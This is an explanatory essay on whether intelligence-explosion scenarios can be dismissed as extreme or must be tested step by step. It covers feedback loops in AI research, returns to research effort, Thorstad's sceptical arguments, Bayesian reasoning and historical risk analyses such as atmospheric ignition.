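# Intelligence-explosion scenarios: whether they can be dismissed as extreme or must be tested step by step

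## What an intelligence explosion is and the steps it requires

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The better systems do more of the research, or do it faster, and progress speeds up until years of advances fit into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in roughly this sense.

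The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly follow. Later writers, including Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), quote his 1965 version. In it, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

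Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That prediction, which Vinge's *Technological Singularity* reproduces, was wrong. His guess about the design was more accurate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

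The argument is hard to fault until the word "unquestionably". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good assumes the process repeats, with the first machine designing a second, the second designing a third, and so on. But repetition doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose each machine works twice as fast as its maker, but each further improvement takes three times as much work to find. Each round then takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the process slows down even though every machine is better than the last. An explosion also requires a premise that Good's passage leaves unstated, which is that each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty.

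Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pick out the same sentence of Good's. In their models, even AI that does all the research may fail to set off an explosion, because ideas get harder to find or because some other input limits the loop. Good may still be right, but that depends on quantities, and examining them requires knowing what goes into an AI system.

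### What goes into an AI system

A neural network is a program made of many layers of simple connected units, with a number, called a weight, for the strength of each connection. Nobody writes its skills in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers usually build one. They collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the network over this data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the result, for example by having the model attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. They can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Most gains used to come from bigger models, more data and more computing during pre-training, but since the start of 2025 a growing share has come from post-training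 and longer computation. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI research is all the work of making such systems better. It includes the engineering, the experiments and the choice of what to try.

Compute is computing power, which in practice means specialised chips and everything needed to run them. Developers use it to train models, run experiments and run copies of finished models. The final training run takes a small part of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments.

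Algorithmic efficiency is how much a given amount of compute achieves. It rises when researchers find better methods, even without new chips. One way to measure it is to track how much training is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 per year.

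AI labour is the research work that running copies of AI systems supplies, measured by the human work it replaces. In the simplest models it is a product:

AI labour = compute devoted to research × algorithmic efficiency

Say a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of a system that does the work of one engineer. Someone finds a way to run the same system on half the computation. The same chips now run 20,000 copies, and the company has doubled its research staff without buying anything. (A saving in training works less directly. It lets the company train a more capable system on the same chips, and how many engineers that is worth is harder to say.)

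Counting labour this way assumes that enough extra researchers can make up for a lack of talent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much research it produces per unit of compute. The paper likens gains in the latter to growth in the population of automated researchers, which doesn't make them more talented. The simple formula implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models, and the paper rejects this as implausible. Ord calls this kind of population growth a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

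### A faster pace and an accelerating one

The claim that AI speeds up AI research can mean several things. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, note that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for progress that needs no humans. Recursive self-improvement has been happening for years in the loosest sense, but may never happen in the strictest.

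In an example with invented figures, AI takes over all the research at a company whose stock of chips stays fixed. The first doubling of algorithmic efficiency then takes six months instead of the year the human staff would have needed. It also doubles the company's AI labour. Whether the next doubling is faster or slower depends on how much more work it requires.

If the next step requires three times the work, the company will take nine months to complete it with twice the labour, and thirteen and a half months to complete the one after that. The company gets a one-off speed-up that leaves it further along than it would have been, but its pace then falls back.

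If the next doubling requires exactly twice the work, the extra labour just offsets the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes six months. Progress is then faster but steady. With a fixed supply of chips, even a small deviation from that exact balance would make progress speed up or slow down, though a company that keeps buying chips could sustain a faster pace even where the feedback loop alone would slow.

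If each doubling requires only one and a half times the work of the last, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.5, then about 3.4, then about 2.5. This is self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as acceleration that AI systems can maintain without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and g its proportional growth rate, (dA/dt)/A. With outside inputs fixed, g rises with A if the acceleration sustains itself, and falls as A rises if the loop is slowing down. Economists often express the dividing line as a single number, the returns to research effort, or r, which must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

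Taken literally, the accelerating series contains infinitely many doublings within 24 months. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The broader sense does not require this, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Researchers who use such equations typically think the equations hold for part of the process and then stop being accurate.

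Faster but steady progress deserves more attention than it tends to get. Ord gives the example of AI research running ten times as fast. The curve of progress keeps its shape, but each year brings what would have been a decade of human progress. This could happen even if there are good reasons to rule out runaway acceleration.

### Three feedback loops

Better methods are only one route by which AI can help to build better AI. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops.

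In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, training data and post-training methods that go into their successors. Technical staff at AI companies do this work now. An intelligence explosion produced by this loop alone, with the stock of chips fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion.

In the chip design loop, AI does the thinking work at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that chip manufacturers depend on. Better chips allow more capable AI, which then works on improving chips further.

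The chip production loop needs robots to build and run the chip factories and to mine and transport the raw materials. More factories mean more chips and more AI, and the AI designs better robots.

The software loop could run fastest because its delays are shortest. Training a new leading system takes about three months, and refinements after training take much less time. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing enough new chips to match the existing number of AI chips would take about a year. A new factory takes years to build. Software work is also the most likely to be automated first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can learn from their own workflows. In chipmaking, by contrast, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other firms, and testing an idea often requires a physical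 experiment.

Even within the software loop, cycle times vary widely. Ord estimates that redesigning a scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and instructions, takes seconds, while redesigning pre-training takes months. He expects the very short loops to stop producing improvements quickly because they don't change the model itself.

The software loop would be faster than the hardware loops, but Davidson and colleagues think it is less likely to accelerate by itself. They give it about even odds, against roughly 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. They call these numbers very rough and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The figure for production is high because, if robots can build robots and factories, twice as many machines can build twice as much. So even if the software loop failed to accelerate by itself, a slower explosion could still come through hardware.

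### The chain of five steps

Good inferred an intelligence explosion in a single step from the premise that a machine can design better machines. The argument has five steps when it is spelled out for present-day AI and extended to the consequences that people hope for or fear.

1. AI systems can do research tasks. They have to write the code, run the experiments and, in the end, judge which ideas deserve a try. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff at that company first used chatbots for short snippets of code and later had agents that could write and edit entire files.
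2. Faster tasks make research as a whole faster. A researcher who gets her code in a minute where she used to need a day gains little if the experiment then waits a week for free chips.
3. AI labour grows faster than ideas get harder to find. This is Good's missing premise.
4. Compute and waiting time do not stop the acceleration. Experiments use chips and training runs take months, however many AI researchers are standing by.
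5. The gains reach beyond AI research and change the world. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI systems could become superb at tasks where a quick test settles whether an answer is right, and improve much more slowly at everything else.

A speed-up needs only steps 1 and 2. A company can truthfully report both while still far from an explosion. To hold the faster pace on the same chips, its AI labour must at least keep up with the rising difficulty of research, which is the break-even version of step 3. Self-sustaining acceleration needs step 3 in full and also step 4, because adding AI researchers achieves little if they are all waiting for the same chips.

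An intermediate case is harder to classify. If handing research over to AI suddenly made progress, say, twenty times faster, with no further acceleration, years of advances would fit into months for as long as that pace lasted. Davidson and colleagues are willing to call this an explosion. It relies less on step 3 but heavily on step 2, and it still requires step 4, because experiments and training runs would have to keep up with the twentyfold pace.

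Step 4 has different requirements if the explosion happens through hardware. The supply of compute grows, so a chip shortage is less likely to end the process, but each cycle has to wait for factories.

Step 5 is separate from the explosion itself. AI research could accelerate enormously inside a few companies while hospitals, farms and building sites carried on much as before. AI could also transform those workplaces without steps 3 and 4, at the pace of ordinary progress, which would give people more time to see the change coming.

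## Whether a claim can be dismissed because its conclusion is extreme

Some people think the five steps don't need checking, because an intelligence explosion is so far outside ordinary experience that the argument for it must contain a mistake somewhere, even if no one can point to it. *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, is an example. It considers growth of 30% a year in the world economy and notes that this would be unprecedented, because people would have to consume massively more food, energy, housing and everything else.

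"Unprecedented" is accurate, and it is a decent reason for doubt. The difficulty is to say how much doubt it justifies.

### The case for dismissal

People hold surprising claims to a higher standard. Most would believe a neighbour who reported a dog in the park but doubt her if she reported a tiger, because mistakes and jokes are far more common than loose tigers. Claims about an intelligence explosion seem much closer to the tiger report, so the usual slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence would apply to them.

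Predictions of this kind also have a poor record. I. J. Good thought his ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000, and many AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s were also too optimistic. Many models of an intelligence explosion use a hyperbolic curve, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising and the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot used the same type of curve in *Doomsday* to calculate that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

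Economic history is another reason for doubt. Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's list of inventions from that period: electrification, the internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet. None of them permanently raised the growth rate. Perhaps each only kept growth from slowing down, and AI will do the same.

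Another objection is that it would be odd to be living at such a moment. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, takes AI very seriously but raises this objection to his own view in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and only one can be the most important. He therefore puts the starting chance that it is this one at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation could last for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million.

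### Thorstad's argument

The philosopher David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University makes the most careful sceptical case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis he attacks has three parts: self-improving AI systems become more intelligent, their intelligence grows at an accelerating rate, and the growth continues until it causes a fundamental break in human history. He grants, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the claims about growth.

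He first shows how much growth the hypothesis needs. Its advocates usually imagine machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. If intelligence grew 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would still take twenty years. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a hyperbolic model in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

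Thorstad calls these claims extraordinary, by which he means that their prior probability, before anyone looks at the specific evidence, is low. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or offering a few suggestive considerations, is therefore not enough. Advocates must give "many excellent reasons", and he thinks a low probability is appropriate until they do.

He adds four reasons to expect slower growth. First, good ideas become harder to find, which a later section examines. Second, a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Third, some physical limits are close. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Fourth, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing have brought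 roughly linear improvements. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

The argument about linear improvement depends heavily on how improvement is measured. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a rating that rises in a straight line describes odds that rise exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth and says that no one has offered a plausible one. There is now at least one candidate, the length of the AI research tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time human experts need. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems could complete only seconds-long tasks in 2023 and can now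 complete tasks that take experts hours to days. It is debatable whether this measures intelligence, but it does measure research work, which matters more for the feedback loop.

Thorstad then turns to an argument in favour, Chalmers's proposal that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers argues that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, and an average person led one to design a computer and the other to design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that the argument conflates intelligence with design ability. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

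Bostrom's argument is more explicit. Let I be a system's intelligence, P the design effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") and R the effort that one unit of improvement requires ("recalcitrance"). Then

dI/dt = P / R

Suppose a system contributes design effort in proportion to its intelligence, so P = cI for some constant c. If R stays constant, dI/dt = cI, which is ordinary exponential growth and may be quite slow. Bostrom instead assumes that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, with R = 1/I. Then dI/dt = cI², which is hyperbolic growth and reaches infinity in finite time.

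To support this assumption, Bostrom imagines that the capacity of AI systems doubles every 18 months on roughly constant effort, and he compares this to the historical pace of improvement in chips and software. Thorstad replies that the historical effort was far from constant. Keeping up the pace of improvement in chips between 1971 and 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort, so R was rising, while Bostrom needs it to fall.

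This is a good objection. Thorstad thinks that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial", but nearly all of his paper is about particular mechanisms. Only the demand for extraordinary evidence relies on how extreme the claim is. That demand also risks counting the same doubts twice. If the prior is low because ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks are common, a sceptic who starts from that prior can't use the same facts again as further evidence.

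Thorstad's target is also a much stronger claim than an intelligence explosion that fits years of progress into months, which requires neither infinity nor machines as far above us as we are above mice. In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he complained that some people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis and deny that anyone ever meant the strong one. He called the weak version a different claim that needs a different discussion. He is right, but the weak version also deserves a higher prior. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes roughly this middle position: the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but self-improvement that quickly changes AI capabilities enough to matter for safety is credible.

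### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Thorstad opens his paper with a complaint from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, about "a tendency" to dwell on radical long-term outcomes. The panel dates from 2008–2009, when Eric Horvitz was the society's president, according to Horvitz (2014), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, though Thorstad writes that the society convened it "recently". Horvitz commissioned the panel's study and co-chaired it with the computer scientist Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two of them.

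The AAAI panel reviewed earlier writing on the subject, and its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), records "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The group that discussed the matter wanted scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explain why. The interim report doesn't give those reasons, so it is evidence of little more than what a group of leading researchers believed in 2009.

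The report also includes a recommendation, which Thorstad doesn't mention, that is close to a request for step-by-step testing. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. According to the report, this work should improve understanding of how likely they are.

The date matters because the panel met when AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing. Selman's later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, describe a change of mood among "a good fraction" of AI researchers within about five years. He attributes it mainly to machines starting to see and hear. Neural networks made this possible, though many researchers had abandoned them before they began to work.

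Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, as did another member of the panel, Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto. The paper treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility, although *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that its signatories regard one as far from certain. Two signatures out of 25 don't reverse the panel's verdict, and someone can think an event unlikely and still want governments to prepare for it. But the 2009 panel is hard to use as the settled opinion of experts when the man who commissioned and co-chaired it now asks policymakers to treat the matter as urgent.

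### Which history sets the prior

A prior usually comes from a reference class, a set of past cases treated as comparable. The steady 2% growth figure comes from one rich country over 150 years, but Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in world output has accelerated significantly over the last 10,000 years.

He also offers an explanation for both patterns. For most of history, more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when people in richer countries started having fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could again pay for extra workers and researchers, and the loop might restart. On this account, the 150 steady years are less informative about an economy in which a company can copy its researchers than about one in which human beings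 are hard to multiply.

Population figures also show the acceleration. Yakovenko (2025), in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population first grew exponentially at about 0.05% a year, a timescale of 2,080 years. Growth then gradually sped up and became hyperbolic around 1700. If his curve is extrapolated, it reaches infinity in 2030, close to the date that von Foerster and his colleagues calculated. Nobody expects that to happen, and Thorstad cites projections in which population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

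Accelerating growth has happened before, and it stopped long before it reached anything like infinity. This is evidence against the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, which needs acceleration to continue through many orders of magnitude. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that AI research could accelerate for a few years and then level off.

Karnofsky acknowledges a debate about whether the data show growth accelerating continuously or a few separate eras with different growth rates. He cites a model that extrapolates from past data to predict explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but he warns against putting much weight on it because it does not fully fit events as sudden as the industrial revolution.

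Jones himself doesn't treat the steady 2% growth as a reason for dismissal. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, though he expects weak links, the tasks that machines don't speed up, to slow the process. National income also measures the fifth step, the effects on the wider world, and is a very poor measure of the research loop. Between 2019 and 2026 the US economy grew at roughly its normal pace while algorithmic efficiency, on the estimate given earlier, improved about 2.5-fold every year.

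### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky's essay is about AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He first thought forecasts of such AI this century were "too wild". He came to think that this reaction usually has a reasonable argument behind it, which is that some simple way of looking at the claim makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder who expects her start-up to become the next Google may have a good business plan, but almost no start-ups become the next Google. He thinks the right response is to work out how unlikely the simple view makes the claim, then see whether the evidence is strong enough to overcome that improbability.

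He begins with the argument about special times. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today are among the very earliest, and early centuries are more likely to be decisive. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries. That averages 1 in 1,000 per century, far higher than 1 in 10 million. But he puts the chance that this is the most important century at between 15% and 30%, and he says other evidence must account for the remaining gap of about a hundredfold. He thinks some of that evidence comes from economic history, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before.

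The simplest way to turn the record of failure into a probability is Laplace's rule, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). If people began trying to build human-level AI in 1956 and had failed for 65 years by 2021, the rule gives 15/81, or about 19%, for success by 2036. Sixty-five years is a short record of failure; after 3,000 years, the rule would give 0.5%. A more elaborate version that Karnofsky cites gives best estimates of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

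He also doubts that the record of AI hype is as bad as its reputation. The main period of overconfidence about human-level AI ran from 1956 to 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

One reason for caution about Karnofsky's argument is that Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, produced most of the reports he relies on. Another is that his priors concern the arrival of very capable AI, which is much closer to the first step of the chain than to the third. They don't include a probability that AI labour will outpace the rising difficulty of research. Equally, the argument about special centuries challenges a claim that an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on, because research could speed up enormously in this century and again, with greater consequences, in a later one.

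His most general objection is that some sceptical rules lead to the same conclusion whatever the facts are. Presumably some people do live in the most important century. If they follow a rule of always rejecting the idea that their own century is the most important, they will be wrong and will have no way to find out.

A causal process can't be ruled out just because its results are hard to accept. A nuclear chain reaction runs away if each fission triggers, on average, more than one further fission. In 1939 physicists began counting the neutrons released by each uranium fission to find out whether uranium could do this. The prospect of a bomb that could destroy a city was a good reason to hope for a low count, but it was not evidence that the count would be low.

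An extreme conclusion is a reason for doubt when reaching it requires more things to go right. Suppose each doubling of AI capability has a 90% chance of leading to another that is at least as fast. The chance of ten in a row is then about 35%, and the chance of fifty in a row is about 0.5%. The longer run is less probable because each doubling is another chance for it to end. How much less probable depends on the 90% figure, so the basis for that figure has to be examined.

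### High stakes and Pascal's mugging

The opposite mistake is to let high stakes substitute for evidence. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises, in return, to use magic powers to create 10^40 happy lives. The passer-by puts the chance that this is true at one in 10^20. But expected value is probability multiplied by value, so the expected gain is 10^20 lives, and handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. If the passer-by still hesitates, the mugger can promise more lives.

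In his interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad uses figures of this size to explain a common worry about longtermism, whose strong form is the view that improving the far future is the most important thing to do now. He isn't sure he wants to press the objection himself, because the rules that would avoid it have their own problems. If there is a cap on how good an outcome can be, a vast number of extra happy lives adds almost no value near the cap. Ignoring small probabilities entirely creates other difficulties.

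Whatever the solution, the mugger's promise only increases the value at stake. It gives the passer-by no reason to think the magic is real. Similarly, the possibility that an intelligence explosion might cure diseases or cause human extinction is no evidence that one will happen.

High stakes can still justify investigating a claim. Suppose a study costs 1 unit and, if the danger is real, has a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 10,000 units. The study is worth its cost if the probability of the danger is above 1%. If the loss is ten times as large, that threshold falls to 0.1%. Higher stakes lower the probability at which a danger deserves attention, but they don't make the danger more probable. Chan and colleagues claim only that the danger deserves attention when they write that "the high stakes warrant serious further attention".

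Attention is limited, however. Thorstad complains that philanthropists have moved very large sums towards AI safety and away from programmes that save a life for about $5,000. A reply to him needs an estimate of how probable the scenario is, and nobody can derive that from the size of the stakes.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how a low prior and new evidence combine. In its simplest form it uses odds:

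odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a finding is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on an intelligence explosion, then learns of four independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds rise to 6 to 1,000 (a probability of about 0.6%) after the first finding, 36 to 1,000 (3.5%) after the second, 216 to 1,000 (18%) after the third, and 1,296 to 1,000 (about 56%) after the fourth.

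None of the four findings is extraordinary, and a ratio of six is only modest evidence. But several ordinary pieces of evidence can together be extraordinary if they are independent.

That condition is hard to meet. If the other three findings only repeat the first in different words, the total ratio is 6 and the probability stays at 0.6%. Four encouraging results from one company or one dataset may overlap almost as much.

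Even a small chance of a shared error can greatly weaken the combined evidence from the four findings. For example, each finding might turn up 60% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If the findings are independent, all four turn up together about 13% of the time when the claim is true and 0.01% of the time when it is false, which gives the ratio of 1,296. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that a common flaw, such as a bad way of measuring progress, produces all four findings whether or not the claim is true. Even if the other chances are adjusted so that each finding alone is still six times likelier when the claim is true, all four now turn up together about 1% of the time when it is false, a hundred times as often as before. The combined ratio falls to about 13, and the probability that the claim is true falls from 56% to 1.3%.

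The table shows the same calculation for other starting points.

| Odds before the evidence | Four independent findings | The same findings with a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 99% | 57% |
| 1 to 100 | 93% | 12% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 56% | 1.3% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 1.3% | 0.01% |

The starting odds matter a great deal, as Thorstad says, and so does the quality of the evidence. Findings can also lower the probability. A finding that is six times more likely if the claim is false would cancel one of the four. Several of Thorstad's objections, if they hold up, are findings of that kind.

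An extreme conclusion can therefore justify a lower prior, perhaps a much lower one, but it can't show that the evidence will be too weak to overcome that prior. Someone who starts from Karnofsky's lowest figure, 1 in 10 million, would reach about even odds after nine independent findings, each six times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. A sceptic can learn whether such findings exist only by examining the scenario's steps, and so can't reject it just because it is extreme.

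## How to test a scenario step by step

Splitting a scenario into steps helps to test it only if each step is precise enough to be proven false. Otherwise, the list can be as vague as the prediction it replaces, and anyone who already believes the prediction will probably find every step plausible.

### The procedure

Each step should claim that one thing causes another, so that researchers can look for both the cause and the effect. One such claim is "More AI labour makes algorithmic efficiency grow faster even if the number of chips stays the same", whereas "AI becomes superhuman" only names an outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply this approach to human extinction scenarios in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They require a separate argument for each causal link, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others. For instance, an AI system that writes excellent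 code is evidence for the first step towards an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show how fast ideas are getting harder to find.

Each step then needs a measurable quantity, a threshold the quantity must reach, and an observation that would count against the step. Here is one way to fill these in for the five steps from AI research to extreme effects in the world.

| Step | Quantity | Threshold | Observation that would count against it |
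|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems can do research tasks | Share of research work, weighted by human hours, that AI completes to a usable standard | Close to all of it, for a fully automated loop | Success levels off on open-ended work, such as choosing experiments, while it keeps rising on tasks with a quick test |
| 2. Faster tasks make research faster | Pace of research with AI, divided by the pace without it | Roughly tenfold, if a one-off jump is to fit years into months | Tasks finish many times sooner, but whole projects do not |
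| 3. AI labour outgrows the rising difficulty of ideas | Returns to research effort, r | 1 | Good estimates of r fall clearly below 1 |
| 4. Compute and waiting time do not stop the acceleration | Extra progress from extra AI labour on a fixed stock of chips | Enough to keep the growth rate rising | Companies multiply their AI labour, yet progress still follows the number of chips |
| 5. The gains reach the wider world | AI performance and output in other fields | Depends on the effect in question | AI research runs several times faster for years while other fields barely change |

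Some of these entries are much better than others. Step 3 has an exact threshold, while the threshold for step 5 depends on whether someone predicts a few more new medicines or a world economy that grows by 30% a year.

The last column matters because it would be empty for some arguments. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) considers the argument that a mind smarter than any human would find opportunities nobody has thought of, so its powers may exceed any limit people can now calculate. He admits that this argument from "unknown unknowns" seems impossible to defeat, which would make it insensitive to reality, and he tries not to rely on it.

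The next task is to identify which steps are necessary for the conclusion. If a necessary step fails, that route to the conclusion fails, however strong the other steps are. But another route may still work, such as one through hardware if software progress can't accelerate on its own. Anyone refuting the scenario has to address every route or specify which one they are addressing.

Probabilities come after that. The chance that a chain of three steps holds is

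P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2)

Estimating the third probability "given 1 and 2" is hard because a forecaster has to imagine a world where the first two steps have already happened and ask what else would probably be true there. For example, if AI already does nearly all the research at a leading company, people have presumably overcome some problems that look like serious obstacles today.

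Finally, the width of each estimate shows where more evidence would help. Suppose two steps each have a probability between 85% and 95%, while the third could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. With the two firmer steps at 90%, the probability of the whole chain ranges from 8% to 73%, depending on the third. With the third step at 50% and one firmer step at 90%, varying the other firmer step across its range only moves the result between 38% and 43%. A year of research should therefore go to the third step, as long as research can narrow that estimate. Often it can't. Yudkowsky thinks the date of an intelligence explosion would be extremely useful to know, but he sees no reasonable way to get strong information about it.

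### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists have tested claims more extreme than an intelligence explosion in much the same way. During the development of the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller reportedly calculated that the heat of the explosion might trigger runaway fusion in the air and burn up the planet. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says he raised the concern with colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division.

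For the atmosphere to ignite, the bomb must heat some air until nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. The burning region must then gain energy faster than it loses it, or the reaction dies out. The natural measure for this last condition is the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which must stay below 1.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked out the ratio in a 1946 report. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such temperatures, so the three physicists chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for instance, that nuclei would react practically every time they collided. They compared the energy released by these reactions with the energy that hot electrons lose as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The report's abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with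 a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, gives the result: "The energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains".

The margin shrank as the assumed temperature rose. At the highest temperature, the energy losses were less than three times the gains, a small margin when the whole planet was at risk. But there were two further barriers. To sustain the reaction at such temperatures, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air tens of metres in radius, far beyond the capacity of any weapon then under consideration. In a hot region that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

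The three physicists still called further work highly desirable, because their argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor. By then the first test explosion had been carried out, in July 1945, after earlier calculations that may have differed from theirs.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, asked what would have to be different for a runaway nuclear reaction to succeed. One answer was an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the real one, plus a bomb of 20 million megatons. Stating a threshold this way is helpful because readers can see how far the real world is from it.

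### Whether a collider could make a dangerous black hole

Before the Large Hadron Collider began smashing protons together, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) lists what would have to be true for that to happen.

1. Gravity becomes strong enough at the collider's energies to make black holes at all, which requires extra dimensions of space.
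2. The black holes last. Standard theory implies that they would evaporate in about 10^-27 seconds.
3. They lose their electric charge without evaporating, although physicists trace both processes to similar quantum effects.
4. They grow fast enough inside the Earth to matter within about five billion years, the remaining natural life of the solar system.

Giddings and Mangano consider the first condition somewhat unlikely, the second exceedingly improbable and the third very hard to reconcile with any consistent physics. They granted all three anyway, rather than multiplying three small probabilities and stopping there. After setting out the case that black holes evaporate, they proposed to "test the hypothesis that the statements of this subsection are false". Estimating a step given the earlier ones means assuming, as they did, that the earlier ones hold.

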